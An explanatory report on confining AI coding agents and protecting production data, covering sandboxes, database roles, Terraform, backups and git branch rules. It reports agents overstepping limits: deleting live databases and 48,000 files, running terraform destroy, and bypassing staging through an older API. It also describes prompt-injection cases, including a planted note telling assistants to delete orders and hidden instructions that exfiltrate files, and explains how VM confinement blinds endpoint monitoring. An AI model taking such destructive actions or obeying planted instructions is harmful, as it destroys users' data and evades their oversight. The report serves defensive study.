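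Finally, the script tries to download a library for checking postal addresses. The connection fails because workspace-write blocks network access unless the user enables it. The error goes back to the model like any other command output.

Codex's next step depends on the approval policy, which sets when it must ask the developer for permission. Under the usual policy, it can ask her to allow the download, and it must ask before editing a file outside the workspace. If she has set the policy to "never", Codex doesn't ask and the sandbox's restrictions stay in place, so it has to finish without the library or report that it couldn't.

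Some approvals are separate from the sandbox. Codex always asks before it uses a connected app's tool labeled "destructive", even if no shell command is involved. This protection works only if the tool's developer has applied the label.

An ordinary commit writes to the .git folder, so it needs approval when that folder is read-only. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside .git, so an agent can commit without leaving the sandbox. It also handles the network differently, by forcing commands to connect through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of allowed addresses, which starts empty. Most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed address. With this sandbox on, a command like the one in the Opus 5 case would probably have failed before it reached the live database.

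### Online for setup, offline for work

Codex also runs in OpenAI's cloud, where the agent has no access to the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, OpenAI creates a container, copies in the repository at the chosen branch, then runs a setup script. This script has full internet access, so it can download the libraries the project needs. It can also use secrets that the user has stored for it, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts.

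The agent then works offline by default. It edits code, runs tests and corrects its mistakes in a loop, using whatever the setup script installed. When it finishes, the user sees an answer and a list of the changes, and can open a pull request.

The offline phase limits damage to remote systems as well as leaks. An agent in this container could find a working token in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did, and still have no way to send a deletion request to the hosting company. But it also can't download a library that the setup script didn't install, or read a library's current documentation online.

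OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how users who need more network access can allow anything from a short list of domains to the whole internet. A setting can limit requests to three HTTP methods meant for retrieving information, which blocks the methods normally used to upload, change or delete it. OpenAI also supplies a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading software, including github.com, google.com and azure.com, which host many other services.

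### Fewer interruptions

A team can let a confined agent work with less supervision because its mistakes can affect fewer things. If a command can write only to the project folder and can't use the network, a person gains little from approving it in advance. The team can then let routine commands run inside the sandbox and require approval only when the agent tries to reach outside it.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from 2025, reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. At that rate, a developer who used to answer 50 prompts a day would answer 8. The developer could then review those 8 more carefully, since people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

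The figure measures interruptions, and Anthropic calls the reduction safe without comparing the number of accidents before and after. The figure also comes from the company's own staff, and a team that constantly needs new websites or files outside the project would probably see a smaller reduction. Still, the sandbox almost certainly reduces interruptions, because in this mode it replaces the prompt for most commands.

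Vyskočil and colleagues want to let agents run for long periods without step-by-step approval. They argue that most of an agent's value comes from working this way, because it can compile, test and correct its own work before returning to the user. They think strong confinement makes this freedom acceptable.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

A process sandbox normally lets the agent write to the project folder, which it needs to do its job, and permission to write usually includes permission to delete. A sandbox that only confines the agent to that folder therefore can't stop it from deleting the wrong files there. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a Codex user describes a clean-up step that was meant to remove a small temporary folder but appears to have deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The user suspects that the folder's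 name got lost as the command passed through several programs.

A larger case followed in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim, in a since-deleted Reddit post, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described the project as software for analysing historical stock-options data.

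The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed those links into the real project and emptied the folders there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

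The deletion also damaged the .git folder, which held the project's local history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. Nobody has independently confirmed the losses.

The agent was probably not in a sandbox. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows, and neither he nor SC Media UK reports that the developer was using WSL2, a container or a virtual machine. A sandbox might not have saved the files. One that checks where links lead would have blocked the deletions if the real project was outside the agent's workspace, but would have allowed most of them if the agent was working in the real project. A read-only .git folder, as in Codex, could at least have preserved the committed history, if the protection covered the folder the links led to.

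The damage in this case was limited to one person's work on one computer. No customer lost data, and SC Media UK's reference to "production code" is misleading if it suggests a live service. A personal development environment is the right place to let an agent work freely only if its owner could accept losing it, and this one apparently held the only up-to-date copy of the project. A backup that the agent could not write to would have let the owner restore the work after a short delay.

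### An allowed address allows everything behind it

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit an agent's access to both files and the network. If an agent can read private files and contact any address, it can send those files out. If it can write to any file, it can change something outside the sandbox and use that to reach the network.

Most agents need some network access, so their users or developers draw up a list of permitted domains. Anthropic found a weakness in its own list after an outside researcher reported a problem in Cowork. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, which Cowork needs to run. The API also accepts file uploads, so if a user put a file containing an attacker's hidden instructions in the shared folder, Claude could follow them and upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

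The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The network proxy let the traffic through because it was going to a permitted address. Anthropic now thinks of each permitted domain as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available at that domain. The company fixed this gap with a second check, which passes requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine.

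The same problem affects more familiar domains. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its documentation, from May 2026, that allowing github.com can let data leave the sandbox, since people can upload files there as well as download them. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the site's name and cannot see what an encrypted request contains. A short list of allowed domains therefore restricts an agent less than it appears to if one of them is a large service with many functions.

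Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, but that the proxy it wrote itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it's a good reason to examine the custom parts of a sandbox first.

### What the security team can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to spot suspicious programs and file changes. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Claude runs inside a virtual machine, and the boundary that confines it also blocks the monitoring software, so the virtual machine appears on the host as a single process with unknown contents.

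Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The difference matters when damage takes seconds, as at PocketOS, although live monitoring might have been too slow there as well. Commands in a process sandbox are easier to monitor live because they run as ordinary processes on the host. A company that moves its agents from process sandboxes to virtual machines may therefore gain a stronger boundary but lose some of its ability to notice when something goes wrong inside it.

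### What stricter confinement costs

Vyskočil and colleagues at a German research centre built Terok, an open-source environment for coding agents. They first assumed a container would be enough, but soon added three more safeguards. A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user allows them, and keeps a log. A store outside the container holds credentials. The agent pushes its code to a separate copy of the repository, and a person decides what moves to the real one.

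The paper doesn't test how well this works, and it describes the drawbacks without measuring them. Users have to review the agent's changes before passing them on, which the paper acknowledges is a burden and "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent is trying to hide something. They can, however, review the combined result instead of every step. As of August 2026, pull requests and issues could not pass through the separate repository, so an agent could not take part in the discussions where much of a team's work happens.

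*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) provides measurements and starts from a weakness common to many agent tools, in which a check approves the name of a file or command but the action then affects something else. The Windows junctions are an accidental example, since folder names in the mirror led to files in the real project. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), lets the agent access files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker. For each request, the broker identifies the actual file, program or address that would be affected, decides whether to allow the action, and checks again when it carries it out.

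Commey tested a macOS prototype against 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already fully controlled the agent. He also ran the attacks against simpler setups, including one modelled on the command sandboxes in current products.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Single operations completed | Whole workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, no protection | 74 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
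| List of permitted tools | 66 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Permitted tools plus a command sandbox | 56 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 of 74 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The security result is impressive but needs qualification. ZTAC blocked 58 attacks outright and held another 14 for a human reviewer, who took no action in the test. A tired reviewer might have approved some of them. The comparison also somewhat favours ZTAC, because 11 of the attacks target request authentication and approval handling, where the simpler setups have little or no defence. Both attacks that succeeded sent a disguised secret to a permitted address, the same limit Anthropic ran into with Cowork.

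Commey chose attacks that probe known gaps and imitated the commercial products instead of running them, so the high number for the command sandbox doesn't mean that such sandboxes fail three times out of four in practice. Still, one group of eight attacks is worrying because all of them succeeded against the command sandbox. In these attacks, the agent left a file in the workspace for a program outside the sandbox to use later. Confining the agent's commands doesn't help much if the developer's own tools later run what the agent wrote.

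ZTAC adds little delay. A request through the broker takes about 4 milliseconds, and starting a program takes 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without ZTAC. Its main drawback is that it blocks three workflows. One needed a program to start another program, which build tools do constantly. Another needed a Python virtual environment, a standard way to keep one project's libraries separate from another's. The third used a common shortcut for committing changes, but a slightly longer sequence of commands works instead. The 46 single operations also produced 8 approval prompts, all of which a simulated reviewer accepted.

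These results come from scripted requests on one small Python project, so a real agent might find more ways around the restrictions or get stuck more often. Commey also found eight flaws in his own system while building and reviewing it, seven of them the kind it was designed to prevent. He fixed them all, but their number suggests that strict confinement is hard to get right, even for someone focused on it.

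When a sandbox makes work inconvenient, people may turn it off and lose its protection. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user says the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, so they switched on Full Access. They later found that about 240 gigabytes had disappeared from a drive.

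## How can production data and infrastructure be kept out of reach or made recoverable?

A developer can switch off the sandbox on her own computer, so production needs limits that don't depend on her settings. Whoever runs production can give it a separate database, network and cloud account, and keep copies of its data where no agent can delete them.

### One variable, two databases

Before the SaaStr accident, Replit used a single database for each app, which made changes simpler but riskier, as Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Replit separated development from production in July 2025, but developers at first had to move changes to production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

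By the second half of 2026, each Replit app had two databases. In the agent's sessions, the variable DATABASE_URL holds the address of the development database. The published app gets the address of the production database instead. If the agent runs a script that empties the database at DATABASE_URL, it deletes only development data. With this design, the script that erased Lemkin's records would probably have erased only test data.

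Replit also stops the agent from modifying the production database directly. For most apps, the agent can still read live data through a read replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

These limits cover only the database that Replit manages. Some apps use an outside database instead, and the user stores its address among the app's secrets. Replit says its agent can check those secrets, so storing a live database's address there may let the agent reach that database.

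A bad change can also reach production when the user publishes, because Replit then uses a tool called drizzle-kit to apply the development database's new structure to production. Suppose the bookshop ran on Replit and its agent renamed the column "note" to "delivery_note". A rename looks the same as deleting one column and adding another, so Replit asks the user to confirm that it is a rename. Without that confirmation, publishing deletes the old column and every note in it. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a temporary copy of production, and applies them only after the user approves, but a user in a hurry can still approve a bad change.

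Buggy code reaches production data in the same way. A faulty clean-up job deletes only fake orders while the agent is testing it. Once the user publishes the app, the job runs with the production database's address and deletes real orders.

### Read-only roles

An agent investigating a fault in production usually needs to read data but not change it. A database administrator can give it a read-only role, which is a database account with permission only to read. The database then rejects any attempt to write.

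Checking the text of each command is a weaker substitute. In SQL, the language of most databases, commands that read data begin with SELECT, but a SELECT command can also call a function that makes changes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore rejects an opening SELECT as proof that a command only reads data.

How well a restricted role protects data depends on exactly which operations it forbids. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents built on four small open models tasks in an invented shop. The tasks contained unannounced hazards, such as a request to free disk space on a nearly full server. In half the trials, the agent had the access that each database's quick-start guide provides, usually administrator access. In the other half, it had a restricted role that could read and write data but could not, for instance,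 delete a whole table. The table below shows the number of trials in which the agent permanently destroyed protected records, excluding those in which it destroyed only a backup copy.

| Database | Quick-start access | Restricted role | Main cause of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 | Deleting rows, which the role allows |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 | Deleting rows, which the role allows |
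| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 | Emptying a whole database, which the role forbids |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 | Deleting records or whole topics (streams of records), which the role forbids |

The Valkey losses were high partly because the experiment kept production data in the database where every connection starts.

When the restricted role blocked agents from emptying or dropping a table in the disk-space task, they sometimes did the same damage by deleting rows from it, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Prompt injection caused other losses. A support note in the shop's data contained an instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order, and agents that obeyed it caused 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL losses under quick-start access.

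A strictly read-only role would have blocked all of those deletions, though Kaya and colleagues did not test one. Their models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a current commercial agent would probably make these mistakes less often, but the database would enforce the role the same way for any model.

An agent with a read-only role can write a fix for a problem it finds, but a person or the deployment pipeline has to run it. The role also doesn't keep customers' details private, because the agent can still read them.

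### Test data and the faults it hides

A team can keep personal details away from the agent by giving it synthetic or masked test data. Synthetic data is invented, and masked data is a copy of real records with the names, addresses and other personal details replaced.

Test data is safer but can hide faults. Suppose the bookshop's agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address. The rule works on a hundred invented customers, then fails in production because a married couple share an address. Masked data can also hide the problem if the masking script gives every customer a new random address. The script has to give identical addresses the same replacement.

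Replit warns its users about this rule and several similar changes. For example, adding a required field with no default value can fail on a table that already has rows, and changing a data type can fail if some existing values don't convert.

Development and production also differ in ways that better test data can't fix. When a user publishes, Replit does not copy the development database's triggers (actions that run automatically when data changes), functions or access grants, so a feature that relies on one of them may work for the agent but fail for customers. Replit's newer development databases don't use encrypted connections, while its older hosted ones required them, so the same connection settings can work with one and cause an error with the other.

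Some faults appear only under real traffic. *Production-safe migrations*, a set of course notes, warns that adding an index to a table can block all writes to it while the database builds the index. The block can go unnoticed on a test copy, where no customers are placing orders, but in production it stops them from ordering until the index is built.

A fresh copy of production, such as Replit's publish preview, would reveal the couple's shared address. But it again contains real customers' details and still lacks their traffic. Some faults will first appear in production however good the staging environment is, so a team needs a way to undo them.

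### How a rename can delete a database

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in text files and use a program to build what the files describe. This practice is called infrastructure as code, and HashiCorp's Terraform is a widely used program for it. Terraform keeps a state file that links each entry in the text files to a real object in the cloud. It compares the text files with the state file and produces a plan that lists what it would create, change or destroy.

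Suppose the bookshop's production database runs on AWS, and its entry in the files is called *shop*. A developer asks an agent to tidy up the names, and the agent changes *shop* to *orders*. In a code review, this looks like a single changed word.

The plan looks very different. Terraform matches entries to real objects by their names, so by default it treats a rename as an instruction to destroy the old object and create a new one, as HashiCorp's *Refactor modules* explains. The reviewer would see lines like these, based on a sample plan in KodeKloud's *Moving Resources with the moved Block*:

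```
# aws_db_instance.shop will be destroyed
# aws_db_instance.orders will be created
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The new database would have the same settings as the old one but normally none of its data. To avoid this, the agent should have added a "moved" block, which records that the two names refer to the same object:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.shop
  to   = aws_db_instance.orders
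}
```

The plan then shows that *shop* "has moved to" *orders*, with nothing to add, change or destroy (Bellavance, 2021, *Using the Moved Block in Terraform 1.1*). The block has to stay in the files until every environment has applied it. If an agent removes the block because it looks obsolete, and the bookshop has applied the rename in staging but not in production, the next production plan will again propose to destroy the database.

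A reviewer can catch this by reading the plan as well as the changed files. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, so nothing is added between review and execution. Without a saved plan, Terraform shows a new one and prompts for approval, but the auto-approve option skips the approval step.

Terraform's *prevent_destroy* setting makes it reject any plan that would destroy a protected object, but it doesn't help with the rename. According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, the setting works only while it is present in the object's entry, because Terraform doesn't copy it to the state file. Once the agent has renamed the *shop* entry to *orders*, the existing database is no longer protected. The *orders* entry still contains the line, which is misleading, because there it protects a database that doesn't exist yet.

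AWS would refuse a request from Terraform to delete a database with deletion protection on, because AWS stores that setting with the database itself. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) states that the setting is enforced in the web console, command-line tool and API. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that protection is on by default for databases created in the console, but AWS's *deletionProtection*, a page about the API, says that it is off unless requested. Terraform works through the API, so a team that creates its databases with Terraform should request protection explicitly.

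Anyone with permission to modify the database can still turn off deletion protection and then delete the database. An agent might do this after reading the error message, so its role should not include permission to change the setting. Deletion protection also covers only the database as a whole, so a command that deletes every row would still succeed.

### Two and a half years of coursework

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site for free data engineering courses. His accident on 26 February 2026, mentioned earlier, deleted all homework, projects and leaderboard entries from two and a half years of courses. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the evening in detail (Grigorev, 2026).

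Grigorev wanted to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's Terraform files to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m., Grigorev let Claude Code run Terraform from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new objects and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find and delete only those duplicates.

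While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across so that it could compare the two sets of objects. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. The agent then proposed *terraform destroy*, which deletes everything Terraform manages in the current workspace, as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he didn't stop it. At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

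The command worked as designed but used the wrong state file. A plan would have listed the course database among the objects to destroy. Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, so Terraform probably never stopped for anyone to read that list. Deletion protection at AWS would still have saved the database. *prevent_destroy* would probably have worked here too, because nobody had removed the database's entry from the configuration files.

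### Separate networks and separate accounts

Grigorev's servers and database were in a private network, which outsiders could enter only through a guarded gateway machine. A private network can stop an agent from connecting directly to the live database, even if the agent has the correct password. It made no difference here because Terraform sent its requests to AWS's management API, not to the database. That API accepts requests from anywhere on the internet if the credential is valid. The agent at PocketOS deleted a volume through its hosting company's API in much the same way.

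Separate cloud accounts protect against that kind of request. A credential for one AWS account can't access another unless an administrator grants it permission. If AI Shipping Labs had been in its own account, with its own credential and state file, *terraform destroy* could have deleted only the new website. Grigorev now says he is considering separate accounts for development and production. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own case supports this, because *terraform destroy* is a standard command with legitimate uses.

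Some hosting companies offer a similar boundary inside a single account. On Railway, an administrator can restrict an environment so that other team members can see that it exists but can't read its settings, logs or stored secrets. They can still release new code to it by pushing to a branch, so the restriction doesn't keep bad code out.

### Copies outside the failure domain

A failure domain is a set of things that one fault or command can destroy together. Jarmak argues that the means of recovery should be kept outside the failure domain of what they are meant to recover. If a company loses its database, it permanently loses everything written since the last usable copy outside the database's failure domain.

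Suppose the bookshop takes 400 orders a day and copies its database at 2 a.m. every night. It stores the copies with another company, under a credential no agent can read. If an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the newest copy is 21 hours old and the shop loses about 350 orders. Staff could perhaps rebuild those in a few days from confirmation emails and payment records. If the only copy outside the failure domain is three months old, the shop loses about 36,000 orders. PocketOS appeared to be in that position for the first weekend after its data was deleted.

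Grigorev thought he could restore his database because AWS took a snapshot of it every night at 2 a.m. When he looked for the latest snapshot, he found a record of it but couldn't open it. AWS deletes a database's automated backups along with the database unless the user chooses to keep them, so a single deletion could destroy both Grigorev's data and his nightly snapshots. Manual snapshots and backups copied to another region are kept when the database is deleted.

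Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 per cent to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days after a deletion. If the recovery had failed, Grigorev had a plan to rebuild the course then in progress, but the older courses would have been lost.

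A copy stored beside the original is an even worse backup. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the shop kept a full copy of its orders table in the same database. In 215 of the 392 trials under quick-start access that ended in permanent loss, the agent destroyed only that copy. In one task, the agent was told to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. Other agents deleted it to free disk space.

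Kaya and colleagues also ran scripted mistakes, without a model, against four common databases. Without a backup, 68 of 80 mistakes permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none did, but the conditions were ideal because the backup was fresh and nobody had placed an order since it was made. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restore, so anyone who restores these databases after an accident should check the list of accounts.

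A backup also has to work when someone needs it, and GitLab discovered in 2017 that its regular backups didn't. Grigorev now has a script that tests his every night. About an hour after the backup, it builds a new database from it and runs a simple query. The script then stops the new database but keeps it until the next night, so he always has a recent copy ready to start. He also stores separate backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so *terraform destroy* doesn't delete them, but an agent with an administrator's key to the same account probably still could.

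### Soft deletes and staged changes

A soft delete hides something immediately but doesn't erase it for a set period, during which the owner can undo the deletion. When the PocketOS accident happened, Railway did this for volumes deleted in its dashboard but not for those deleted through its API.

Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API within days and announced the change in *Changelog #0288* on 1 May. Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) includes a post by Crane saying that PocketOS had its data back by 27 April, three days after the deletion.

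Railway also stages changes made in the dashboard, such as adding a service, editing a setting or removing a database, and applies them only after the user reviews and deploys them. Railway's own agent has to stage its destructive operations too. Staging existed before the PocketOS accident but did not prevent it because, as Abdelwahab concedes, the agent involved bypassed it by calling an older part of the API directly. Staging covers only the changes that pass through it, whereas a soft delete covers every deletion request if the service builds it into the deletion itself.

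The main weakness of a soft delete is that it runs out. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday. If nobody had noticed until Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would already have ended. The periods vary widely between services:

| What someone can undo | How long they have |
|---|---|
| A dropped table in ClickHouse, an analytics database | 480 seconds by default |
| A deleted volume on Railway | 48 hours |
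| A deleted database on AWS, if support can recover it | Up to six days |
| A removed production database on Replit, through support | Seven days |
| Unwanted changes to data in a Replit production database | Seven days by default, and up to 28 on some plans |

The last row depends on point-in-time recovery, where the service keeps a continuous history of the database and can return it to any second within the period. This is the most useful of these options for an agent's mistakes because it can also reverse the damage from a command that deletes or overwrites rows but leaves the database in place. Railway's soft delete would not help in that case.

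### What a restore can't bring back

Restoring a database to its state at 11 p.m. also removes every order customers placed after that time. Waghmare and Sufi ran a small test of this problem using files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Putting the saved copy back restored the original but erased the other person's work every time. Merging the two versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

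Replit's restore has the same drawback. It replaces the live data, and the user can then go back to an earlier moment but not forward again. Replit lets users view the old data before restoring it, which is worth doing if only one table is damaged. Restoring the data doesn't restore the app's code. If the agent changed both, the user also has to roll back and republish the code, or the app may query columns that no longer exist.

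A team has to know what the agent changed before it can decide what to restore, and it shouldn't rely on the agent for that information. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, at least a fifth of the agents that caused damage left no usable account of it, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting. Comparing the damaged database with the last good copy is slower but much more reliable.

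Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. PocketOS met only the first, because Railway had an off-site copy. Crane couldn't reach that copy himself, and by the time Railway restored it, customers had already arrived at rental counters where nobody could find their bookings.

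## Why does a shared branch need tighter limits than an agent's own branch?

Code is usually easier to restore than data, because git stores each saved version and normally copies the whole history to every developer's computer. A mistake on an agent's own branch therefore does little harm. On a shared branch, the same mistake can break colleagues' work, remove it from the shared history or go straight to customers.

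### What a push changes

A commit is a saved version of a project that also records which commit came before it. A branch is a pointer to one commit, and its history is that commit and the earlier ones git reaches by following these records back. When a developer makes a new commit, git moves her branch's pointer to it.

The team's server keeps its own pointer for each branch. A push sends the server new commits and a request to move the branch's pointer to the latest one. The server normally moves it only if the new commit descends from the current one, so that no commits drop out of the history. Colleagues then fetch the branch and build on it.

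Suppose the bookshop's agent pushes a broken change to its own branch, where nobody else is working. The developer can fix the branch, delete it or replace its history with a force push. Many developers routinely force-push to tidy up their commits before a review.

Everyone who fetches a broken change from the default branch inherits it, and their tests start failing for reasons unrelated to their own work. The team can revert the change, but anyone who has built on it may have to rework their code, and reverting a migration's code doesn't restore a column that the migration deleted. A force push can also remove colleagues' commits from the branch. In many projects, a push to the default branch starts a deployment.

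### How a force push removes other people's work

The bookshop's default branch, main, is at commit C when the agent starts. While it works, one colleague pushes D, which fixes the checkout page, and another pushes E, which updates the tax rates. The agent hasn't fetched either of them. It commits F on top of C, which leaves two different histories:

```
Server:        A - B - C - D - E    (main)
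Agent's copy:  A - B - C - F        (main)
```

The server rejects an ordinary push because F doesn't descend from E. The agent should fetch D and E, combine them with F and push again. If it force-pushes instead, the server moves main from E to F, leaving only A, B, C and F on main. The checkout fix and the new tax rates are no longer there. If main deploys automatically, the shop goes back to charging the old tax.

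D and E still exist in the second colleague's clone, the copy of the repository on her computer. She can merge F into her branch, which creates a new commit that descends from both E and F. She can then push that commit with an ordinary push, because it descends from F.

She has to notice the problem first, though. Git reports a "forced update" when she next fetches, but the message is easy to miss. If she pulls with the rebase option, git may treat D and E as deliberately removed and drop them from her local branch too. Even then, she can normally find E for about 30 days in a local log of where her branch used to point. Recovery is harder if D and E came from cloud agents whose containers no longer exist. The server may then hold the only copies, and it eventually deletes commits that no branch leads to.

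Git has a safer option, *--force-with-lease*, which replaces the branch on the server only if it is still at the commit last recorded in the pusher's copy. The agent's copy records main at C, but the server has it at E, so the push fails.

However, a fetch updates the agent's record of main without changing its own work. If the agent fetches after the refusal and repeats the same command without combining the histories, its record now includes E, so the push succeeds and removes D and E. An editor that fetches in the background can cause the same problem. The agent can avoid this by naming C explicitly as the expected commit, or by adding *--force-if-includes*, which also checks that its branch has incorporated what it fetched. Neither option helps if the agent uses a plain force push, so a team that wants to rule this out has to make the server refuse force pushes to main.

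### How a push reaches production and its secrets

A deployment pipeline consists of workflows, which are scripts that run automatically after events such as a push. On GitHub, the workflow files are in the repository along with the code, so a push can change both the program and the instructions for testing and releasing it.

The bookshop's agent may have no credential for production, but the release workflow has one. If the agent can push to main, the workflow will use that credential to install the agent's code on the live site, so production is within the agent's blast radius.

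Keeping the agent on its own branch doesn't fully solve this, because many teams run tests on every branch. If the test workflow can read a production password, so can any test script the agent writes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* warns that workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions, depending on the configuration. GitHub therefore treats Copilot's cloud agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, who shouldn't have access to the project's secrets. Workflows don't run on the agent's code until a person approves them.

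Requiring approval before workflows run delays the test results that the agent needs to correct its own work. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval, though it is still required by default. Skipping it is reasonable if the workflows that run on the agent's branch hold no valuable secrets and can't change anything important, but it's a bad idea if they share a production credential with the release workflow.

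Teams can also protect releases. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* describes deployment environments on GitHub, which can require approval before a job continues and restrict the job's access to secrets. If a release requires approval, a bad push to main still affects colleagues, but someone must approve the release before the change reaches customers.

### GitHub's rules for its cloud agent

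Copilot's cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull requests. The branch is normally a new one with a name beginning *copilot/*. But if someone mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it works on that pull request's branch, which may belong to a colleague who is still using it.

GitHub allows only people with write access to the repository to start the agent, and never shows it comments from anyone else. The agent's pull requests begin as drafts, and it can't mark them as ready for review. The repository's branch rules also apply to the agent.

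The person who asks Copilot for a change can't approve the resulting pull request. Many teams require approval from someone other than the author so that two people consider each change. If the requester could approve Copilot's work, one person could both request a change and approve it. GitHub can identify the requester because each commit lists Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author.

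An agent on a laptop usually pushes through its user's account, so GitHub treats the user as the author of the pull request. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, so any approval has to come from a second account. However, GitHub can't check whether a person or an agent is using that account.

### Claude Code's default for pushes to main

Claude Code has moved in the opposite direction. Its auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced the mode as a research preview. At first, Anthropic listed pushing directly to main among the actions it blocked, in a group of rules against bypassing review or affecting other people. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* documents how this changed:

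| Period in 2026 | Pushes that auto mode allowed by default |
|---|---|
| Launch in late March | The session's working branch |
| By the last version before 15 July | The working branch, branches Claude had created, and "routine" pushes to the default branch |
| From 15 July (version 2.1.211) | Any branch of the current repository, including the default branch, except those whose names suggest a deployment |

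Auto mode still blocked force pushes in October 2026. It separately checked pushes to branches with names such as *production* or *release* as possible deployments. It also checked whether a push contained secrets or would cause a workflow to send secrets outside the repository.

The July release also removed a setting that had treated main and master, the two usual names for a default branch, as protected. Anthropic's documentation records these changes without giving a reason. They aren't among the main changes listed in Anthropic's changelog for that day, and *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (Ishikawa, 2026) doesn't mention them either. Anthropic may have wanted fewer needless interruptions, since many people who work alone push to main all day, but that is a guess.

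Under the new default, an agent may push its code straight to main without review. But in November 2026, Anthropic still listed "merging a pull request no human has approved" among the actions that auto mode blocks, so the agent may not merge the same code that way. The two rules make sense together only if the server stops direct pushes wherever review matters. Anthropic notes that the server's own branch protection still applies.

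Relying on branch names has a similar weakness. A push to a branch called *production* gets extra scrutiny, but in a small project where every push to main goes live, main is effectively the production branch. Auto mode blocks production deployments in general, and users can describe their deployment targets to the reviewer, but a team shouldn't count on a model to work out what the team's pipeline does.

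These defaults soon affected many more people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

Users can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before pushing. Anthropic warns that the rule misses a push with extra options before the word "push", because it matches the wording of the command. Codex was stricter in May 2026. Its default local mode required the user's approval for a push because the sandbox had no network access.

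### Rules that the server enforces

A repository's administrators can enforce limits on the server, where they apply to every agent and person regardless of local settings. They usually do this by making main a protected branch. The server then rejects attempts to force-push to main or delete it and, if the team chooses, accepts changes only through pull requests. In the earlier example, the server would have blocked the agent from moving main from E to F, however the agent wrote the command.

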